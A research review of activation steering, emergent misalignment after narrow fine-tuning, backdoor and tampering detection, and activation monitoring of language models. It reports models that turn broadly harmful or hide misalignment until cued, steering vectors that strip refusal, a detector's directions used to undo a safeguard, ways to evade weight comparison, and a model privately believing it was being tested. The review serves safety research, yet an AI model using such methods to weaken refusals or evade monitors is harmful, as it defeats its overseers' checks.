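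The large loss under subtraction makes sense if the hallucination vector represents a willingness to state uncertain things, because the newly learned facts may depend on the same willingness. Preventative steering also causes a loss, of 14 percentage points. Chen and Arditi call this minor, but it might matter to a developer who fine-tunes a model to teach it facts.

### Side effects on refusal

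Chen and Arditi judged side effects mainly by MMLU, which can't detect a change in refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at 13 strengths, starting from zero. The table compares the results, in percentages, without steering and at the greatest strength. "Trait left" is the trait score that remained at that strength.

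| Model | HarmBench ASR, hallucination | Trait left | HarmBench ASR, sycophancy | Trait left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 | 20 → 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 | 48 → 48 | 76.4 |

Steering against hallucination affected harmful compliance much more than it affected hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) came at low strengths, where the trait score was still above 96% in every model. MMLU changed by no more than 2.1 points over any series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, so the fall in compliance would not have shown up in the usual checks.

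The steering may not have made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning. Without steering, the ASR was far higher after training on hallucination data than on sycophancy data (61% versus 8% for Llama). Tang and colleagues infer that the hallucination data weakened refusal and that the steering may mostly have prevented this damage. They don't report the models' ASR before fine-tuning, which would show how much of the original refusal the steering preserved.

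A hallucination vector could plausibly affect refusal. It separates answers that make things up from answers that don't, and a model that doesn't make things up often has to say that it can't answer. The vector may therefore include a general willingness to answer, which also affects whether the model refuses harmful requests. The trait scores could have moved less because they started near their ceiling. A model that hallucinates at almost every opportunity can become less prone to it before its score drops much.

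It is still odd that so much hallucination remained in Tang and colleagues' results when Chen and Arditi had suppressed it completely. The reason could be that Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and Tang and colleagues at only one, or that the training data differed.

The sycophancy results are mixed, and whether the steering appears harmful, harmless or helpful depends on the test set. In Llama, the HarmBench ASR rose by 3.7 points, while the share of unsafe XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench ASR ended where it started, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and the share of unsafe XSTest requests answered rose from 42% to 59%.

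Each point in the audit comes from a single training run, so changes of a few percentage points could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the falls of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering, which appeared in all three models. But the protection was uneven, since the two Qwen models still answered roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe XSTest requests at strengths where their HarmBench ASR was close to zero.

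A developer can't tell from the audit whether preventative steering is safer than subtraction. Tang and colleagues tested subtraction only on the original models, which had little of either trait to remove, and measured only the trait and coherence.

### Emergent misalignment

The hallucination data unintentionally affected refusal, and fine-tuning can have much broader unintended effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers ordinary programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

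How often the misalignment appears depends on the questions. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The examples therefore have to suggest an assistant that is willing to harm the user, because learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause the misalignment.

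Later work reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also found it after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. The amount of misalignment also depends on the training method. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on Qwen2.5 32B, training on insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned when they used LoRA and 0.3% when they updated all the weights.

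### Do different harmful datasets share a direction?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the hidden states. For each fine-tuned model, they subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. These directions were very similar across models trained on different harmful datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and a direction from one model could be used to reduce misalignment in others. This suggested that many kinds of bad data cause a similar internal change in a model.

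Several later findings support the idea. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between the hidden-state shifts of models trained on the three kinds of bad advice, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five attention heads most involved in misalignment were the same in all three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing weights associated with one harmful domain before fine-tuning often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

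But many of these comparisons use similar datasets, since bad medical, financial and sports advice all take the form of replies to a person asking for guidance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added datasets in other formats and found much less agreement. Some of these kept the content and changed only the format, for example by turning medical advice into code.

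| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

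Ablating the wrong direction could make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The insecure-code direction can't just be a noisy estimate, because removing noise would probably have had little effect. Datasets in a similar format do seem to share a direction, but someone repairing a model can't count on a vector from another model.

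### Producing misalignment with one vector

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a vector could cause misalignment without changing the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states. They then added this average to the original model's hidden states.

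The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, six from StrongREJECT and ten from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. None of these categories covered insecure code, the source of the vector. Vectors from bad medical, financial and sports advice also raised the rate of harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version answered both harmfully and coherently.

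| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

In every case, steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning and clearly more than the original models, which never exceeded 4.3%. Cao and colleagues also made vectors from models trained on secure code, and these caused no comparable increase. This control matters because even random vectors can weaken refusal, as Korznikov and colleagues showed.

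The effect depended heavily on strength. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to 0.32% of requests at the lowest strength and 37.38% at a moderate one. The rate then fell to 12.78%, and to zero at the highest strength. Only four of the 313 answers at the highest strength were coherent enough to count, so the zero doesn't mean the model had become safe again. The table gives a rate of 23.3% at the same nominal strength that produced 12.78% here, so the two experiments probably differed in some other setting, and the exact rates deserve little weight.

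The choice of test also affects what these results show. Betley and colleagues asked innocent questions and looked for malicious answers. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether the model still refuses. Emergent misalignment and loss of refusal do not always occur together, and Cao and colleagues note that an emergently misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests. Their results are strong evidence that the vector weakens refusal on many subjects, but weaker evidence that it changes the model's character.

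### How much of the training does the vector carry?

The results don't show that the vector contains most of what the model learned from the insecure code. At the lowest strength, which equals the average change itself, the vector had almost no effect, so Cao and colleagues had to amplify it. They also added it at only a few layers, while fine-tuning can alter all of them. On StrongREJECT, the vector can't simply be reproducing the effect of fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B, because fine-tuning didn't raise the rate of harmful answers, while the vector from that run raised it from 2.2% to 20.5%.

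Averaging probably helps to explain the result. What the model learns about a particular programming task differs between prompts and tends to cancel out in the average, while a change shared by every prompt remains. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B often put irrelevant code into its harmful answers to StrongREJECT, with an average score of 40 out of 100 for unrequested code, compared with 11 for the steered model. The vector seems to carry the broad harmful tendency but much less of the habit of adding code.

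Nadaf's experiments suggest that this tendency was available before the training began. Nadaf told the original Qwen2.5 14B that a speaker was either reckless or cautious, then had it read the same answers in both cases. Because the answers were identical, the difference in hidden states could only reflect the description of the speaker. This difference gave a small subspace that was similar across four unrelated subjects. Adding it to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned but still coherent, compared with 27.7% for a model fine-tuned on bad advice. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment.

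One reading is that training on bad data makes the model play an evil character it already learned in pretraining. A few thousand examples could then have a broad effect because they only have to select an existing character.

Li, Dai and colleagues object that fine-tuning doesn't affect all prompts equally. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's hidden states. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern either.

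Both findings can be right. A pre-existing persona could supply the harmful content, while the prompt's similarity to the training data determines how strongly the model expresses that persona. A fixed vector adds the same amount on every prompt, so it could reproduce the persona without reproducing the dependence on similarity.

### Does subtracting the vector repair the model?

In one test, subtracting the average change from a fine-tuned model only partly reversed the harm. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma-3 4B, which accepts images, on about 1,500 examples of racial stereotyping. They then computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models and subtracted it during use. On unrelated questions about images, the average severity of the worst of three answers rose from 1.4 out of 100 before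 the training to 70.7 after it. Subtraction lowered it to 50.4 at best. At another layer, subtraction at the same strength left it at 69.1, probably because the answers became less coherent.

Other attempts to repair a misaligned model during use have also fallen short:

| Model | Edit during use | Reduction in misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | Subtracting the average change | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Ablating Nadaf's persona subspace | 36% |
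| Llama-3.3 70B | Selective steering towards honesty | 41% or 49% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ablating the model's own direction | 52% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Ablating the model's own direction | 71% |

The models, training data and scoring all differ, so the order of the results means little. For the Llama result, Herbster and colleagues used a vector taken from the model before its harmful training. Fixed-target steering cut the misaligned rate from 40.7% to 24.2%, and reflection cut it to 20.8%. Both methods raised the model's honesty under pressure above its original level, so restoring a model's honesty evidently doesn't always make it harmless.

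A vector can cause misalignment but fail to repair it. For example, suppose an answer turns harmful when the component of the model's activations along some direction exceeds 1.5. The component is 0 in the original model, and fine-tuning raises it by 1 on prompt A and by 5 on prompt B, an average of 3.

| Version | Prompt A | Prompt B | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 5 | 1 of 2 |
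| Original plus the average | 3 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Fine-tuned minus the average | −2 | 2 | 1 of 2 |

Adding the average works if it pushes each prompt past the threshold, but subtracting it works only if the amount is right for each prompt. Here, subtraction overcorrects A and leaves B harmful. Li, Dai and colleagues found larger effects on prompts close to the training data, and that kind of variation would cause this problem. Ablation avoids it by removing the whole component, whatever its size, but can't remove changes that the training made in other directions.

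Permanent edits have not done better. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the persona from the weights after training, and the tendency survived all of them. After one edit, the same small amount of steering as before brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the new direction lay in the subspace the edit had supposedly cleared. All three edits used the same method to translate the subspace into weights, so a better method might still work.

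In Gulati and Raval's experiment, further training worked better than subtraction. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject lowered the severity score to 40.8, still far above the original 1.4.

### Preventing the change during training

Preventing the misalignment has worked much better than removing it afterward. Kaczér and colleagues independently tested preventative steering by adding an evil vector to Qwen2.5 7B while training it on four kinds of harmful data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the subject of the training data.

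| Training data | General, no defence | General, steered in training | Same subject, no defence | Same subject, steered in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

On average, the steering prevented about 97% of the general misalignment and made the answers more coherent. It also kept the model from fully learning the narrow behavior in the training data, except when that data was insecure code. This may be welcome when the data contains harmful advice, but the steering could also block useful learning. It did not do so in two tests with harmless data. The model learned an artificial algebra task about as well as without steering, and its accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

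Adding an evil vector interfered with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on school arithmetic from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak evil vector in place, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38.3%. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it writes itself, so a vector that disturbs its reasoning also degrades its training data. The evil persona alone is probably not the cause, because accuracy reached 91.0% when a system prompt told the model to be evil.

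That system prompt is an example of inoculation prompting, which follows the same logic as preventative steering but supplies the trait in words. It was less effective against misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model. Kaczér and colleagues prefer a third approach, which adds a few safe examples to the training data, chosen because a misaligned model would assign them especially low probability. With 5% extra data, this prevented about 94% of the general misalignment without interfering with learning the narrow task. Adding safe examples didn't interfere with reinforcement learning either, but they tested this only with randomly chosen ones.

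Removing the harmful subspace during training, instead of adding to it, can also prevent misalignment. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the hidden states throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped learning to give bad advice in the subject it was trained on, so the edit may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Nadaf also tried blocking weight updates along the same subspace, which had no effect (26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without the block).

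A model that gives few misaligned answers may still have learned the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each could produce a model that behaved well on standard questions but became broadly misaligned when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training data, such as insecure code. The experiments didn't include preventative steering, but inoculation prompting is the method most similar to it, so developers have good reason to run the same test on models trained with a persona vector.

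## Detecting an edited model or a steered run

A model can behave well on standard questions and still carry a harmful trait, as the experiments on conditional misalignment showed. Someone who downloads a model or uses one through a service may therefore want to know whether anyone has altered it. This involves three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others: whether the stored weights have changed, whether something is editing the hidden states during use, and whether the resulting behaviour is unsafe.

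| Example | Weights changed | Hidden states edited during use | Behaviour unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model with refusal ablated from its weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medical fine-tune that kept its refusals | Yes | No | No |
| Service that adds a JSON steering vector | No | Yes | On some requests |
| Original model under a successful jailbreak | No | No | Yes |

The simplest check of the weights is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. But harmless changes alter the hash too. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) gives the examples of converting a model to another file format and quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely). A hash also doesn't show what a change does, which most people who download a fine-tuned model need to find out, since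 they already know its weights have changed.

### Reading the difference between two sets of weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the answer in the weights themselves. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts each weight matrix of the original model from the matching matrix of the fine-tuned one. If the difference is ΔW, fine-tuning has changed the matrix's output on an input a by ΔW a. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the difference into simple parts:

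ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and the σ values are the sizes of the parts, largest first. Suppose the largest part has σ = 3 and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an input has a component of 2 along v, this part adds 3 × 2 × u = (3.6, 4.8, 0) to the output. It adds nothing if the input has no component along v.

The method is well suited to detecting backdoors, in which a certain phrase in the prompt makes the model drop its safeguards. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on a single fixed input, the total change has only one such part, however many steps the training takes. Real training uses varied inputs, but a trigger that recurs in many examples should still leave a few large parts.

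WeightWatch takes the 20 largest u directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the hidden states and each direction. It flags any later conversation in which a token's similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, so it needs no examples of the trigger.

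The false-alarm rate falls as WeightWatch processes more ordinary conversations. Among n similar conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of being the highest along a given direction and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, skipping the last three layers, so after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. Keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the model's doubles the limit to about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same conversations.

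| Backdoor training | Triggered conversations flagged (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100 | 0.20–0.42 |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 66.7 | 0.24 |
| Full fine-tuning, two types of trigger | 100 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93.3 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8 | 0.70 |

BEAT, an earlier method that examines only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts on the models trained with poisoned feedback, at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

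The paper's summary reports detection rates of 93% to 100%, omitting the 66.7% in the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the training with made-up trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words are at most part of the reason. The quality of the backdoored model also seems to matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, poor training data made the fully fine-tuned models partly incoherent, and WeightWatch flagged between 56% and 99% of triggered conversations.

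Even with a false-alarm rate below 1%, most flags can be false when the trigger is rare. If 100 of a million conversations contain the trigger and the rate is 0.5%, the method flags about 5,000 conversations without the trigger along with the 100 that contain it. Someone then has to review all the flagged conversations, or the service has to refuse them.

WeightWatch can also detect questions about subjects that a developer has trained a model to forget or avoid. It flagged 95.4% of such questions for a circuit-breaker model, 91.0% for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 36.2% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The directions it uses can also help to undo a safeguard. When Zhong and Raghunathan steered the circuit-breaker model with them, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 9.6% to 82.1%.

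The tests didn't include models with refusal ablated from the weights, but such an edit should be easy to find by comparing the weights with the original model's. Ablating r from a matrix W leaves W − r(rᵀW), so the original and edited matrices differ by a rank-one matrix whose left singular vector u is r. Safety injection, which strengthens refusal, also makes a rank-one change to a matrix. The comparison would reveal the edited direction in both cases, and testing the model's behaviour would show whether the edit had weakened or strengthened refusal.

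Above all, the method needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected backdoors perfectly in some models and barely better than chance in others. They also acknowledge that WeightWatch is "not adversarially robust". Someone who knows about it could rearrange the fine-tuned weights so that they no longer line up with the base model's, though the weight difference would then be suspiciously large.

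WeightWatch detects a trigger only when somebody uses it, so inspecting a model before use can find a backdoor only if the test conversations happen to contain the trigger. It is better at finding common habits. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and read the ones that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Qwen2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, while Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo 7B had one or two. On prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji half the time, OLMo 26% of the time and Llama 6%. But OLMo had no direction related to politics, even though political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of its fine-tuning data.

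### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also shifts a model's hidden states on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned and original models on 10,000 random web texts. They averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions.

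They converted this average vector into the words the model most associates with it. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its hidden states, to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". When they steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

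Minder and colleagues did not want to rely on their own reading of such clues, so they gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models included six emergently misaligned ones and one that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers. A comparison version could only question the fine-tuned and original models. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

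| Information available | Broad aim identified (%) | Grade of 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 82 | 24 |
| Traces and 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| 50 questions, no traces | 39 | 1 |

The reference model doesn't have to be the exact version that someone fine-tuned. In tests with false facts, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model it came from, and the traces remained about as useful, even though the difference then included the effects of all the ordinary chat training.

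Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, training can reduce the loss by pushing the hidden states towards a representation of cakes on every input. They tested this by resetting the hidden states' component along the average difference to its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

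Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 on average no longer identified even the broad aim. In Llama-3.2 1B, a tenth as much unrelated text was enough, although the model learned less of the false information. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A model without a trace may therefore still have had harmful training. GPT-5 was also told that each model had been fine-tuned, so the 91% measures how well it identified a known change and has no corresponding false-alarm rate.

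A newer approach compares each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that their method helps an auditor use the weights to find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. It also requires the base model.

### Testing safety structure without the original

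Messenger offers a test that can run on a model alone. It uses 16 pairs of prompts that share their wording but differ in harmfulness, such as asking how to build an explosive device or a birdhouse at home. The test takes the difference in means between the two groups as its direction, then measures how far apart they lie along it:

separation = (mean component on harmful prompts − mean component on harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation

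The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. If the means are 4 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the separation is 3/0.71, or about 4.2. The test repeats this for attempts to override a model's instructions and for requests the model should refuse, and keeps the lowest of the three results. The model passes if that result is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2. The test takes 10 to 40 seconds.

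An optional second stage compares the model's directions with those of a clean copy. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation of less than 20%. The user needs only a stored file of the clean copy's directions, about 50 kilobytes, and not its weights.

Messenger tested 14 models and found four classes of modification. The table gives separation for harmful content only, and "requests answered" is the share of 20 harmful requests that the model complied with.

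| Modification | Example | Separation | Requests answered (%) | Test alone | With a clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed or never given | Pretrained Llama and Dolphin models | 0.5–1.4 | 75–95 | Critical | Caught |
| Ablation that reduces the separation | Edited Llama-3.1 8B | 3.3 | 93 | Warning | Caught |
| Ablation that mainly rotates the direction | Edited Gemma-2 9B | 4.5 | 100 | Missed | Borderline |
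| Fine-tuning that preserves separation and direction | "Uncensored" Llama-3.1 8B | 5.5 | 97 | Missed | Missed |

The edited Gemma model passes the first stage because the test calculates a new direction for every model. The test measures whether harmful and harmless prompts differ along that direction, which may differ from the one the original model used to refuse.

Messenger counts this model as caught by the second stage, but the figures barely support that. At the layer the test selects, the similarity to the clean model's direction was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, so the model meets both requirements. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 at other layers. A stricter limit would catch the model, but Messenger doesn't report how much harmless fine-tuning would rotate the direction, so the limit's effect on false alarms is unknown.

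The "uncensored" fine-tune is harder to detect. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer between 20% and 90% of the model's depth, so checking another layer in that range wouldn't have helped. Messenger suggests that the training may have changed only the last layers or the conversion of hidden states into words, but hasn't confirmed this. Detecting such a model would require testing those later parts or its behaviour.

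The test can also flag a model that nobody has tampered with. The standard instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B had a separation of only 1.4 and answered 95% of the harmful requests. The alarm correctly identified an unsafe model, but it did not show whether the weights had changed. The test is also likely to flag models that still refuse harmful requests if they were trained with a defence that hides the refusal direction. INSEP, for example, deliberately shrinks almost the same ratio that the test measures.

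The thresholds are uncertain. Messenger chose them using the same 14 models, and when each model in turn was left out of the calculation, the test classified 10 of the 14 correctly. The test uses only 16 pairs of prompts, and resampling them produced 95% confidence intervals with a median width of 3.4, more than the gap between a pass and a critical result. The test also scores the prompts along a direction calculated from those same prompts, which inflates the separation. Llama-3.2 3B scored 8.37, above its 95% confidence interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

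Across all 14 models, those with greater separation tended to give fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was only −0.55. The measure of harmful answers is also doubtful, because it relies on refusal phrases in the first 250 characters. By this measure, the ordinary Llama-3.1 8B answered 57% of the requests, but the same model refused 98% of plain harmful requests in Abu Shairah and colleagues' own test set.

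### Can a model detect steering?

These checks on weights can't detect activation steering, which leaves the stored model unchanged. An operator with full access can inspect the software that runs the model, but a customer of a hosted service can't. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) investigated whether the model itself could report that someone had added a vector to its hidden states.

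They made a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "London", by taking the hidden state for a prompt about the concept and subtracting the average hidden state for neutral words. They then used LoRA to train seven chat models to say whether a vector was present and which concept it represented. During training, they added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the added concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the vector's. The rest had either random noise or no vector, so the model also learned when not to report a concept.

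The tests used 121 concepts that were not in the training set. The table gives percentages, with arrows from before training to after. The last column comes from a separate test on 150 factual questions, in which the vector pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer.

| Model | Added vectors detected | Concept named after training | Steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 → 95.5 | 71.2 | 21.2 → 34.8 |
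| QwQ 32B | 5.8 → 94.8 | 70.8 | – |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.0 → 90.8 | 78.2 | 14.1 → 39.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.7 → 86.9 | 68.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6 → 85.5 | 71.4 | 24.2 → 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 → 50.0 | 38.9 | 33.0 → 45.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8.1 → 43.3 | 29.1 | 33.0 → 42.6 |

In the main test, no trained model reported a vector when none had been added. In other runs with Gemma-2 9B, the false-positive rate was 4% to 6%, depending on which token received the vector. When Gemma was trained with vectors added a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported a vector every time, whether or not one was present.

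Detection depends on the vector's strength and direction. Gemma detected almost no vectors below a strength of 1 and more than 90% at a strength of 2. In theory, a vector is easiest to detect when it points in a direction along which ordinary hidden states vary little. If they have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a vector of length 1 is half a standard deviation along the first and two along the second.

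The training also transferred only to similar vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by other methods and gave them all the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of the vectors whose cosine similarity to the original kind was about 0.8 or more, 64% of those at 0.70, and at most 9% of those below 0.3. It had been trained not to report random vectors, and it almost never did. This is a serious safety gap because Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can make a model answer harmful requests.

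### Detecting a vector doesn't help a model resist it

All five models tested became easier to steer after learning to detect vectors, as the last column of the table shows. Part of this increase arises because the test counts only the intended wrong answer as a success for steering, which excludes incoherent answers. At the highest steering strength, the untrained Qwen2.5 32B gave incoherent answers 55% of the time. The trained models stayed fluent under the same steering, so more of their answers could count.

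The training also weakened refusal. Without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. When both were steered with a vector that encouraged compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. About 22 points of that gap were present without the vector.

The model seems to detect steering separately from producing the rest of its answer. In Gemma, vectors for different concepts start out in different directions, and the later layers gradually turn their effects towards a common direction. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added the predicted final effect directly at the last layer, the model was as likely to report a vector as in an ordinary steered run. Adding the original vector there did not have this effect. The model can therefore use the common direction to report a vector, but its training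 did not teach it to cancel the vector's influence on other answers.

Some models also became much worse at other tasks when they gained this ability. Gemma-2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Reducing the LoRA addition to 70% of its strength brought the scores back to 67.0% and 66.5%, with a detection rate of 77%. Other models lost less. For now, the results matter mainly to researchers who use steering in safety tests, because a model could learn to detect the steering and might then behave differently. The method is not yet a practical way to alert users to steering.

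### Why behavioural tests can miss a narrow change

Testing a model's answers is the most direct way to find unsafe behaviour, and it works whatever caused the behaviour. It caught both models that passed the first stage of Messenger's test. But it covers only the situations tested. *REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) showed that a narrowly altered model can still score as safe on standard benchmarks.

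An average can hide such a change even when the test set includes the affected subject. Suppose a set has 300 requests, ten on each of 30 subjects, and a model answers all ten on one subject but refuses everything else. Its attack success rate is 3.3%, which looks like a good result. Reporting each subject separately would expose the problem, but only for subjects the test's designers thought of. A backdoor is even harder to find because the tests would have to include its trigger.

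Checks of weights and hidden states can narrow the search. If a comparison with the original model points to a particular subject, an evaluator can write many more test requests about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could help when there is no obvious subject to test. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

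With this tool, automated auditors did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used it to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model's hidden states indicated a belief that it was being tested, although its output didn't include this. A behavioural test could miss such a belief, which might also affect the test's result.

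### How far developers rely on activation monitors

Companies that run their own models usually know which weights they are using, and they monitor mainly for unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, classifiers that read hidden states, as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a reviewer model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response, and these can still catch problems that the probes miss.

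Anthropic's interpretability team has made monitoring one of its main concerns. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

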